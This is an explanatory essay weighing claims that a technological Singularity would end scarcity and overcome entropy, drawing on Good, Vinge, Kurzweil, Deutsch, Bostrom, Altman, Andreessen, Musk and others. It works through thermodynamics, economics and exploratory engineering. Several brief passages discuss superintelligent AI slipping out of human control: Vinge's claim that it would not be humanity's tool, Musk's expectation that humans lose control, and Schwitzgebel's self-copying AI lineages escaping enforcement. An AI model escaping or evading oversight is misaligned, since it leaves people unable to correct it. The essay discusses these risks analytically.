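# Would a technological Singularity end scarcity and escape the limits of entropy?

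## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve themselves and other technology faster than people can follow or predict. Most accounts start from superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Some writers expect such a mind to make all goods free, to overcome entropy (roughly, the tendency of ordered things to run down), and to give people full control over their surroundings and themselves. These expectations are usually presented together, but they depend on different facts, some about economics, some about physics and some about what people want, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. Whether or when anyone will build a superintelligence is also a separate question from what it could do.

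"Superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, but only the older meaning matters for the Singularity.

### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a scenario in which engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and then, at slightly higher cost, one with that of a baby Newton. They educate this second machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good thought an "explosive" development in science would follow, meaning one far faster than any before.

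Good (1965) held in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later retellings sometimes drop this condition.

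That argument ends with very intelligent machines and does not promise free goods. Good did discuss social effects in the 1962 essay, where he expected monthly "giant strides" in medicine, but also overpopulation once disease was gone and unemployment once cheap robots could do the work. He thought the machines would need to give useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence had caused.

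The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "the Singularity" the common name for what might follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument and described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected the change to be very fast, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. On this view, minds running such trials far faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals.

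Vinge did not promise free goods either. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. If the Singularity failed to happen, he expected only material plenty, "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". People would probably see a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. His forecasts for the Singularity itself ranged from human extinction to a best case that he introduced as a supposition about "our most extravagant hopes". He came closest to free goods when he described a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time to spare. He called this a wonderful dream, but thought that rules strict enough to make such a servant safe would also make it less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

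The promise of abundance is therefore an addition to the theory of the intelligence explosion, and it has to find support elsewhere.

### Scarcity and post-scarcity

Economists call a thing scarce when having it means giving up something else that somebody wants, which is broader than the everyday meaning of "rare". Bread is scarce even in a full bakery, because the flour, the oven and the baker's time could have been used for something else. The best alternative that people give up to get a thing is its opportunity cost.

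A good can still be scarce when its price is zero. If a museum drops its entrance fee and a two-hour queue forms, visitors give up time instead of money. A good can also be nearly free for each extra user even if it was expensive to develop. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that AI systems take a large fixed investment to develop, after which their owners can often serve millions of people at minimal additional cost. Much of the talk of "free" goods is about the cost of one more copy.

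"Post-scarcity" has a weak and a strong sense. Weak post-scarcity means that everyone can have the ordinary necessities and comforts of life for almost no money or work. Drinking water in a prosperous city already comes close, since people drink it and offer it to strangers without thinking about how much they use. Under weak post-scarcity, people would treat food, housing, medicine, transport and similar goods the same way.

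Strong post-scarcity means that no one has to give up one thing they want to have another, so nothing has to be rationed or priced. Suppose two of a person's close friends hold their weddings in different countries on the same Saturday evening. Free flights and hotels would not let that person attend both in person. Strong post-scarcity would require even this conflict to disappear. Wealth alone, however great, can only bring weak post-scarcity closer.

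### Entropy, the second law and free energy

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state. For example, only one arrangement of 100 coins on a tray gives 100 heads, but about 10^29 arrangements give 50 heads and 50 tails. If the coins start all heads up and someone shakes the tray hard, they will end up near half and half, because almost all the possible arrangements look like that. Further shaking could restore 100 heads, but the chance on any one shake is about 1 in 10^30.

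The same reasoning applies to physical objects, but with far larger numbers. A glass of water holds several trillion trillion molecules. A drop of ink spreads through the water and does not gather again because the spread-out arrangements vastly outnumber the gathered ones. Physicists write entropy as S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements, ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, which is very small.

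Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not fall, apart from tiny fluctuations. This result depends on the system being isolated, a condition that careless arguments on both sides leave out.

Energy never disappears, but burning fuel uses up free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still be turned into useful work. Heat can do work only while it flows from something hot to something colder. In a room at 20 °C, a perfect engine could get about 214 joules of work from every 1,000 joules of heat if the source stayed at 100 °C, and about 33 joules if it stayed at 30 °C. It could get none from a source at room temperature, however much heat the source contained. A ship surrounded by water and air at the same temperature therefore cannot run on the sea's heat, even though the sea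 holds an enormous amount of it.

### What a refrigerator does

Order can still grow in a particular place, as it does inside a refrigerator. When heat Q enters or leaves an object at absolute temperature T, the object's entropy rises or falls by Q/T. The same amount of heat therefore changes the entropy of a cold object more than that of a warm one.

A refrigerator keeps its interior at 4 °C (277 kelvin) in a kitchen at 22 °C (295 kelvin). When its pump removes 1,000 joules of heat from the food, the entropy of the interior falls by 1,000/277, or 3.61 joules per kelvin. If only those 1,000 joules reached the kitchen, the entropy there would rise by 1,000/295, or 3.39 joules per kelvin. Total entropy would fall, which is why heat never flows from a colder place to a warmer one unaided. The motor has to add work, which also ends up in the kitchen as heat, and it takes at least 65 joules to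 keep total entropy from falling. A real machine might use 400, in which case the kitchen gains 4.75 joules per kelvin and total entropy rises by 1.14.

A refrigerator makes its inside more orderly and the kitchen less orderly by a larger amount, using free energy supplied by a power station. Living things, factories and recycling plants follow the same rule. The Earth is not an isolated system, because it receives concentrated energy in sunlight and sends the same energy back into space as diffuse heat. A technology that kept a human body young for a thousand years would not break the second law, as long as it had power and somewhere to put the waste heat.

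### Four claims, each in two versions

The claims made for the Singularity concern goods, entropy, surroundings and the self. Each has a literal version, which enthusiasts sometimes state outright, and a weaker version that is easier to defend.

| Claim | Literal version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Strong post-scarcity: nobody has to give up one wanted thing for another | Weak post-scarcity: everyone has the ordinary necessities and comforts at almost no cost |
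| Entropy | Total entropy falls, or order lasts for ever with no supply of free energy | People keep whatever they choose in good repair for as long as free energy lasts |
| Surroundings | Any state of the physical world that anyone wants, anywhere, on demand | Reliable control over most of the conditions that affect human life |
| Self | Any change to one's body, mind or feelings, at will and without loss | Much longer healthy life, and wide but limited power to alter body and mind |

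One literal version could be true while another is false. If the second law had an exception, people could have unlimited useful energy and still be unable to attend two weddings held at the same time. Someone who could rewrite every feeling at will might stop minding the clash, but would still miss one of the weddings. The weaker versions need no exception to any known law, which makes it easy to slide from a weak version to a literal one. A steep fall in the price of electricity would be good evidence for weak post-scarcity, but no evidence that anyone had escaped the limits of entropy.

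### The chain of premises

The usual argument is that AI that improves itself becomes superintelligence, superintelligence brings technological maturity, and technological maturity yields all four results. Technological maturity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for productivity and control over nature close to the highest physically possible. Each step can fail while the others hold, and the doubts add up quickly. If an argument has five independent premises, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about a third.

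Self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence only if each improvement made the next one easy enough to find. Suppose one redesign adds 10 units of ability and leads to another that adds 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total gain never passes 20. If every redesign leads to another at least as large, growth continues until something else stops it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence, as the central open problem. In 1962, Good allowed that very large brains, natural or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, and that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but he still thought a ceiling unlikely. Even if returns diminish, ability may level off far above the human range.

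The claim that superintelligence would lead to technological maturity assumes that technology is held back mainly by a shortage of intelligence. Vinge makes this assumption in his evolutionary analogy when he treats fast simulation as a substitute for slow trials in the world. Some trials may have no substitute, however. A drug that prevents dementia over forty years may take decades to test. Other work is also slow, such as digging a mine. These are potential bottlenecks, meaning inputs or tasks that production requires and that nobody can expand as fast as the rest. In a note printed with Good's 1962 essay, an editor similarly suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

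All four results also depend on Good's proviso that the machine be docile. Power over nature benefits people only if whoever or whatever holds it uses it for them. Vinge rejected the assumption that the machine would do so, writing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

For goods, the weak version also requires enough energy and material for everyone, production that can grow to match, and owners or governments that let the output reach people who have no work to sell. Zeytoon-Nejad argues more generally that the economic effect of AI will depend on legal and political institutions as well as on what the technology can do. Strong post-scarcity also requires that people want only things that machines can multiply, which excludes things like first place in a race.

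The literal version of the entropy claim requires a loophole in the second law that a clever enough mind could use. Technological maturity cannot supply one, since by definition it stays within what physics allows. The weaker version requires a lasting source of free energy and a colder place to receive waste heat. Even in his most hopeful passage, Vinge kept to this limit, describing immortality as a lifetime "as long as we can make the universe survive".

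Control over one's surroundings depends on how predictable the world is, because a system in which tiny disturbances grow into large ones may be hard to steer even for someone who knows all its laws. It also depends on having no rivals, since two people who want different weather over the same valley cannot both fully control it.

Control of the self requires reading and rewriting a living mind without destroying what matters in it, and the resulting person must be, in some important sense, the one who chose the change. Vinge had doubts about this even in the best future he could imagine. He thought a mind that stayed at the same capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so it would have to grow. He wondered what fellow-feeling the grown mind could have with the one it used to be.

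## The case for complete mastery

On the complete-mastery view, sufficient intelligence would remove every limit that matters in practice. The view's most careful defenders accept that the laws of physics will still hold, but argue that most of what people take for physical limits is really ignorance. Gravity kept people on the ground until engineers learned to make moving air hold up a wing, even though gravity itself never changed. Defenders expect a superintelligence to overcome ageing, hunger and distance in the same way, and eventually to master the stars.

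### Overruling nature without breaking its laws

The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied this idea to the whole universe in *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002). Speaking after several talks on cosmology, he objected that scientists ignore intelligence when they forecast how the universe will end. He thought intelligence would grow powerful enough to change that ending. It would overrule physical forces "not by literally repealing the natural laws" but by manipulating them so skilfully that they produce whatever outcome a civilisation wants.

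Kurzweil gave the example of large asteroids, which have struck the Earth every few tens of millions of years and changed the course of evolution. He said this would not happen again, because people would see the next one coming and send up a probe to blast it out of the sky. Events have supported him so far. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit.

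If an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years, changing its speed now by two centimetres per second will shift its position at arrival by about 6,300 kilometres, roughly the Earth's radius. Stopping it at an approach speed of 20 kilometres per second would take a trillion times as much energy. People who understand orbits and look far enough ahead can therefore prevent the collision with a small effort instead of an impossible one.

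Some tasks offer no such shortcut. Lifting a tonne of rock by one metre takes at least 9,800 joules. Better engineering can bring a crane closer to that minimum but not below it. How far intelligence can replace energy depends on the task, and asteroids are an unusually favourable case.

### From one planet to the universe

Kurzweil extended a trend in computing power to argue that machines would move beyond asteroids into the wider cosmos. In a 2002 talk, he said that the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and in less than a year by then. If growth continued, he said, machines would be using nearly all the available matter and energy in and around the solar system within 200 years, and would then spread outwards.

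If nothing can travel faster than light, he argued, intelligence will then spread slowly. But he conjectured that there might be shortcuts through space, such as wormholes, and that supremely intelligent beings would find and master them. In that case intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years and "manipulate everything according to its will". This is the literal version of the claim about surroundings, put about as strongly as anyone has put it.

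The figure of 300 years comes from multiplying computing capacity by 1,000 every decade for thirty decades, which gives a factor of 10^90. Kurzweil compared this with physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the particles in the universe represent about 10^90 bits. The comparison is loose because it matches a growth factor with an amount of information.

The larger problem is the speed of light. Growing a thousandfold each decade means doubling every year, but a civilisation that spread from the Earth at the speed of light would fill a sphere that grew by only 1 percent in its 300th year. By then the sphere would cover about three parts in 10^25 of the volume of the observable universe. The forecast for the universe therefore depends on the wormholes, which nobody has observed. Kurzweil stressed that this part was conjecture, but others can easily omit that warning when they repeat the forecast.

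Three years later, in the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil conceded more generally that his Singularity would not reach infinite levels of computation, memory or any other measurable quantity, unlike a singularity in mathematics, where a value exceeds every finite limit. He put the capacity of the universe at about 10^90 calculations per second and noted that some theories allow 10^120, which is still finite.

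Kurzweil added that such power might look infinite to people today. In 2002 he had estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, so 10^90 would be 10^64 times as much. But the capacity would still be finite, so its users would have to choose between projects. If two projects each needed all of it for a million years, one would have to wait or both would have to shrink. By Kurzweil's own figures, then, the Singularity would not bring strong post-scarcity.

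In the same epilogue, Kurzweil called it conceivable but speculative that future intelligence could escape this limit by creating and colonising other universes. Its capacity could then grow past any finite level, though the total on any given date would still be finite.

He defended the wormholes and the new universes in the same way, by arguing that if a method exists, a vast intelligence will probably find it. That may well be true, but it gives no reason to think that a method exists.

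### Deutsch's argument from the laws of nature

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more rigorous argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, with the right knowledge.

The argument is that if no law of nature forbids a physical change, such as turning raw materials into a radio telescope, only a lack of knowledge prevents people from making it. If people could never make the change, whatever they knew, something must prevent it every time. That would be a testable regularity in nature. Laws of nature explain such regularities, so a law must forbid the change.

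Deutsch argues that an apparent lack of resources is largely a lack of knowledge about how to use them. His example is intergalactic space, one of the emptiest environments there is. A cube of it the size of the solar system still contains over a billion tonnes of matter, mostly hydrogen. With enough knowledge, people could fuse the hydrogen for energy, turn some of it into heavier elements, and build a space station for a colony of scientists.

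Deutsch's argument is a strong reply to anyone who says that the laws of physics allow a task but humans will never be able to do it. Another strength is that it doesn't depend on a forecast, since Deutsch makes no claim about when anyone will acquire the necessary knowledge. But the argument supports a much weaker conclusion than complete mastery.

Even complete mastery would be subject to the laws of physics, including the second law of thermodynamics, so no amount of knowledge could keep a city in good repair forever without free energy.

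The argument also doesn't establish how quickly a change can be made or what resources it requires. Deutsch's principle covers changes carried out in a given time with given resources, so building a telescope in ten years and building the same one in an hour are different changes. The laws of physics might allow one and forbid the other. Under the principle, each must be either forbidden or achievable, but finding out which takes physics and engineering.

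It also leaves open how much people can have in total. A tonne of steel can go into a ship or a bridge, but not both at once, so scarcity could persist even if each wish was achievable on its own.

Deutsch is also an awkward ally for believers in the Singularity because he argues that human minds can already understand anything that can be understood, and that machines could surpass them only in speed and memory. If he is right, people already have the kind of intelligence that mastery requires, and superintelligence would only help them achieve it sooner. He also holds that problems are inevitable as well as soluble, so he does not expect a final state with none left to solve.

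### What "extropy" means

Some advocates of radical technology use the word "extropy", which sounds like a force that opposes entropy. *The Principles of Extropy*, by José Luis Cordeiro, a former director of the Extropy Institute, traces the word to a 1967 volume on cryogenics. Tom Bell and the philosopher Max More gave it its present meaning in 1988 and used it in founding a branch of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome ageing and other human limits.

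In *Principles of Extropy* (2003), More defined extropy as the extent of a living or organisational system's "intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement". He said the word was a metaphor for everything that helps people flourish, not a real entity or force. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), he repeated that he had not intended it as a technical term opposed to entropy. Cordeiro agrees that the word has no rigorous definition, though he thinks it metaphorically expresses the opposite of entropy.

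Extropy is not a physical quantity. A kilogram of water at room temperature has an entropy of about 3,900 joules per kelvin, but there is no unit for vitality or the drive to improve. Extropy and entropy can also rise together. A hospital that trains better doctors and cures more patients gains extropy in More's sense, but it also increases entropy by turning more electricity and food into waste heat.

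More calls for growth "without bound", but the limits he wants to remove are political, cultural, biological and psychological. He does not list the laws of physics among them, and he looks to space for more energy and materials. He also rejects utopia, and coined "extropia" for a goal that recedes as people approach it. He expects risks, conflicts and struggle even if the transhumanist project succeeds.

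### Abundance through cheap intelligence and energy

The economic version of complete mastery promises free or nearly free goods. The boldest form of this claim comes from the pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2011), whose *Post Scarcity Awareness As An Antidote To Despair* imagined a world in which computers grew on trees, so nobody could sell one. In that world, AI and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) would together use resources so efficiently that all resources would be in effect unlimited and everything would be free.

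Greater efficiency does not imply unlimited supply. If future machines can make a thousand cars from the steel that now goes into one, there can be a thousand times as many cars, but still a finite number. Whether that is enough depends on how much people come to want.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes a more careful promise in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and regards these two as the main limits on human progress so far. With plenty of both, and good governance, he argues that people could "theoretically" have anything else.

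He supports this with two feedback loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, which speeds up research again. Similarly, once people have made the first million humanoid robots, those robots could mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so build more robots, chip plants and data centres. As robots take over building data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of the electricity the centres use. Altman put the average ChatGPT query in 2025 at 0.34 watt-hours. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity used by about 29,000 such queries.

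This argument gives a reason to expect cheap intelligence without new physics, but it offers much less support for abundant energy. Robots that can build data centres could presumably build power stations too, but Altman does not work out how much energy those stations could supply or what else would limit it. Extending the argument to "anything else" also assumes that every other shortage results from a shortage of intelligence or energy. That is plausible for fresh water, which people can make from seawater if they have enough power, but much less plausible for land in the middle of a particular city.

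Altman says developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people really want over the long term. They must then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting one person, company or country control too much of it. He also predicts that people will find new things to want and expect more as their means grow.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar case two years earlier in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he proposed to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". If both became too cheap to meter, he wrote, all physical goods would end up as cheap as pencils, which people lend without caring whether they get them back.

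Andreessen's evidence is mostly historical. Technology has repeatedly solved material problems, from hunger to darkness, and lowered prices in the process. To show that the gains reach ordinary people, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the economic value it creates. This record is good evidence that many prices can fall a long way, but not that they can all fall to the price of a pencil. A pencil weighs about 5 grams and a small brick house perhaps 100 tonnes, so for the house to cost no more than the pencil, it would have to cost about 20 million times less per kilogram.

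The manifesto as a whole does not predict the end of scarcity. Andreessen accepts that natural resource use has "sharp limits", says that techno-optimists are not utopians, and insists that human wants are infinite. If wants are infinite and resources are not, people will always have to choose. He therefore expects markets, prices and jobs to continue forever. He also opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

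### Musk on the end of money

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promises more than either of them. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that the most likely outcome by 2036 was an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026, a partial transcript of the interview). He also predicted that money would become irrelevant within a decade and that people without jobs would receive a "universal high income", The Economist reported in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

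Predicting a high income for everyone is different from predicting that money will stop mattering. A high income for everyone is a form of weak post-scarcity, and it requires money. If money stopped mattering, incomes would too. A post on the Mises Institute's blog, *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?*, suggests that the payments might be for the transition only. The institute campaigns for free markets and has its own objections to government payments, but the suggestion makes the two predictions consistent.

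Musk's argument about money is short. People want money only for the goods and services it buys, he reasoned in remarks that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, quotes. Once machines produce more of both than anyone could consume, money will have no purpose. (The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen only if politics allowed it.)

The argument depends on there being a limit to what people can consume. A person can eat only so much bread in a day, but it is harder to see a limit for living space, travel or computing power, and both Altman and Andreessen expect wants to keep growing. The Mises Institute post adds that producers need prices to compare the costs of different methods, and need them more as production becomes more complex. A superintelligent planner might do without money and still face scarcity, since it would have to work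 out what each use of a tonne of steel displaced.

Musk's second argument is about how governments could pay for high incomes. He proposes that they send people cheques, and says this would not cause inflation because inflation depends on the ratio of money to goods. Suppose output rises by 1,000 percent, to eleven times its present level, while spending only triples. Average prices would then fall by nearly three quarters. The arithmetic is sound, although, as the Mises Institute post points out, prices also depend on how much money people choose to hold. It shows that a government could hand out a great deal of money if output grew enormously, but not that such growth is likely. Falling prices would also imply that people still used money.

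In September Musk was slightly more cautious, telling China Media Group, a state broadcaster, that it was "not clear" to him whether money would even matter (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). He added that anyone who wanted a castle could have robots build one. But the castle would still need a site, and two people who want the same hilltop cannot both have it. Fore notes that Musk has made such predictions for years and kept pushing back the date. Musk also has a financial interest in them, since his pay package at Tesla includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots.

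Musk's most defensible promise concerns medicine. At the White House on 29 September, he said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present, including himself, could get (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). This has good precedent. The banker Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men of his time, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic might cure today. Medical knowledge is also easy to copy. Hilotin's list of other requirements includes reliable and inexpensive robots, plentiful energy and AI medicine demonstrably better than today's. Even complete success would bring only weak post-scarcity in one field.

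Musk's wider promise also leaves unclear who would be the master. In the July interview he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and compared their position to that of chimpanzees among people. Altman makes alignment the first step towards abundance, whereas Musk said he could see no way to stop AI's progress and had decided to look on the bright side. People might live very well if machines they did not control gave them everything, but they would have no mastery over their surroundings.

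Musk also does not claim that anyone will overcome entropy. When the interviewer pressed him on the risk that AI would destroy humanity, he replied that physics predicts the heat death of the universe, a state in which everything has cooled and no free energy remains. He called that destination "terrible" and concluded that the journey was what mattered. If the prediction is right, people cannot have everything they can think of, because they cannot have a universe that never runs down.

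## The case for vast but bounded power

The bounded-power view focuses on the limits that Kurzweil, Andreessen and Musk concede in passing. In this view, superintelligence would bring immense power, but physics and other agents would limit it. Its proponents can be as hopeful about medicine or energy as people who expect complete mastery, but they also try to work out what the limits would be.

The main concept here is technological maturity, Bostrom's term for a near-maximum of productivity and control over nature. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect superintelligence to speed the approach to it. Growth could go outward, as self-replicating spacecraft settled other star systems, and inward, as people gained better health, longer lives and richer experiences. They think growth rates might rise by several orders of magnitude. A rise of two orders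 would turn growth of 3 percent a year, which doubles an economy in about 23 years, into 300 percent, which doubles it every six months. They still see a ceiling, though they call it "surprisingly high".

### The completion conjecture

Deutsch argued that people can achieve whatever physics allows, given the right knowledge. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, goes further with his technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom does not say when this would happen.

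Bostrom argues that useful knowledge accumulates, so progress in one field makes neglected projects in others easier. Weather satellites, for example, became fairly easy to build once engineers had developed rockets and television cameras for other purposes.

The conjecture is conditional on continued development, which may not happen. Human extinction would end it, and Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, below 25 percent. People might also decide to stop. Bostrom doubts that such a decision would last, because it would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. A halt of two centuries would matter greatly to people alive at the time, but it would not refute the conjecture.

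A technology might also be physically possible but too hard for anyone to develop. Bostrom replies that a long series of feasible steps only takes time. The exception would be a hugely complex system that tolerates no errors, and that engineers could neither improve by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. If a machine has a million parts, each with a 99.99 percent chance of being right, and nobody can test them in advance, the chance that all of them are right is about 4 in 10^44. If engineers can test each part and replace the bad ones, the machine may be quite ordinary to build. Bostrom adds that such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route to a radically different human condition. This argument works well for a broad goal such as ending ageing, but is weaker for a capability that only one technology could provide.

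Finally, people may never develop a possible capability because nobody pursues it. The words "important" and "basic" protect the conjecture from trivial exceptions, such as a machine that knits scarves underwater, but they leave its scope vague. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* no longer includes either word and covers every technological capability that physics allows, so it could be refuted if nobody ever built the knitting machine.

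History cannot settle the matter, because nobody can compare the capabilities people have obtained with a list of the possible ones they will never find.

### Bostrom's ladder of utopias

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would then give life meaning. He ranks ideal societies by how much of the human condition they change, as Smith describes in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. The ranking begins with a utopia of better government and culture, which might be feminist, Marxist or something else. Next is a post-scarcity utopia, where resources are abundant but people still have to work to put them to use. This is close to weak post-scarcity. In a post-work utopia, nobody needs a job, although some people may keep one for the status.

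Someone in a post-work utopia would still have to brush their teeth and exercise to stay fit. In a "post-instrumental" utopia, people would not need to make an effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, explains that tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and brain editing could teach them a language without study. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the loss of practical reasons to do almost anything "deep redundancy".

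The last step is a "plastic" utopia, in which people can reshape the physical world and also have autopotency, the power to change their own bodies, minds and inner states at will. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes this as a world where you could do "literally whatever you wanted". But Bostrom said in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), that a solved world would not satisfy every preference, since two billionaires cannot both own the biggest yacht. Physical limits would also remain, according to *New Book Summary* on the website ToSummarise.

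Population would be another constraint. Smith reports Bostrom's argument that land is finite, so countries would have to control population together, and that even rapid settlement of space could not keep up with digital minds that copied themselves freely. The speed of light, which also undercut Kurzweil's forecast, would keep settlement from matching even slow population growth. Between the thousandth and two-thousandth years of expansion, a population growing by 1 percent a year would become about 21,000 times larger, while the space within its reach would become only eight times larger.

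The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom acknowledges such limits but underrates them. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that the first AI system able to copy itself and pass on stable traits will start an evolutionary lineage. If some lineages reproduce faster than others, they will fill the available space, and even beings with no interest in reproducing will have to compete with them for resources. For example, someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy may have to compete for it with ten thousand other superintelligences.

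Such competition need not be violent, since evolution often rewards cooperation. A world government might also prevent it by enforcing limits on copying. But Schwitzgebel suspects that any future without reproductive competition would be unstable, since a single lineage that escaped control could restart the competition. If he is right, a plastic utopia would need permanent enforcement, and people could not do whatever they wanted.

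### Exploratory engineering

Estimates of the physical limits on technology come largely from exploratory engineering, which uses established physics to work out what people could build in principle, without predicting how or when they will build it. The engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular nanotechnology, also called the method "theoretical applied science". Bostrom considers it arguably the best way to judge whether an imagined technology is feasible.

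Space travel is a good historical example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that relates a rocket's final speed to its exhaust speed and the share of its starting mass that is propellant. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. A rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen, with an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, must therefore start out as roughly 88 percent propellant by mass, which is difficult but possible. Engineers still had to work out how to build the pumps and guidance systems, and the first satellite did not fly until 1957.

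Drexler applied the same approach to computers made of molecular rods that slide and block one another. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, has applied it to computers as large as planets and to the settlement of other galaxies. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) brings together several such results, including Sandberg's calculations of how many bits a computer could erase per second if it used the least possible energy for each one.

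A sound design sets a lower bound on future power, since people could build it or find a better one. For example, the programmer Robert Bradbury imagined a swarm of computers that surrounds a star and runs on its light. If the swarm drew 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, and used 10^-16 joules per operation, as Drexler's rods might, it would perform 10^42 operations per second.

Conservation laws, by contrast, set an upper bound, because they apply to every design, including those nobody has thought of. Energy is conserved, so the swarm cannot use more than it receives or has stored. The second law sets a minimum energy for erasing each random bit, called the Landauer bound. At room temperature, 10^26 watts would allow at most 3.5 × 10^46 erasures per second. That is about 35,000 times the lower bound, although the comparison is loose, since one processor operation can involve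 many bits. Computers that avoid erasing bits could also do more logic with the same energy.

The lower bound assumes that Drexler's computer would work. Nobody has built it, and the chemist Richard Smalley doubted that machines could place atoms as Drexler's designs require. But the estimate does not depend heavily on this design. If each switching event used the energy that Gurses gives for logic gates in 2025, the same power would support about 7 × 10^40 switching events per second.

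Gurses's figures also show that improvement can be enormous and still approach a limit. Since 1950, the energy needed to switch a logic device has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion. At room temperature, it can fall by another factor of about 250,000 before reaching the Landauer bound. Counted in tenfold improvements, engineers have come about two thirds of the way.

### What more intelligence can speed up

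Exploratory engineering leaves open how quickly a superintelligence could approach these limits. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up that question in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He used the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes, he observed in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Amodei proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by looking for the other inputs that limit progress once intelligence is plentiful.

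The online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* lists the five limits he identified. The outside world runs at its own speed, so experiments take time. Some problems need data that nobody has collected yet. Some systems are so complex that even an excellent mind cannot predict them well. People may refuse, delay or forbid a change. Physical laws rule some things out.

Suppose that 4 percent of heart attack patients have another attack each year, and that a new drug cuts this to 3 percent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need to observe about 500 attacks, in treated and untreated patients together, to tell the benefit from luck. With 5,000 patients, that takes almost three years, and more intelligence cannot make the attacks happen sooner.

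An AI could, however, produce a better drug. If a new molecule halved the risk, about 90 attacks would be enough to show that it worked, and a trial of the same size would reach that number in seven months. The AI might also find suitable patients sooner, plan the trial better and analyse the results in minutes. It might identify an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts later attacks. In the 1990s, researchers began judging HIV drugs by the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting for patients to fall ill, but they first needed data from patients to show that this measure could be trusted.

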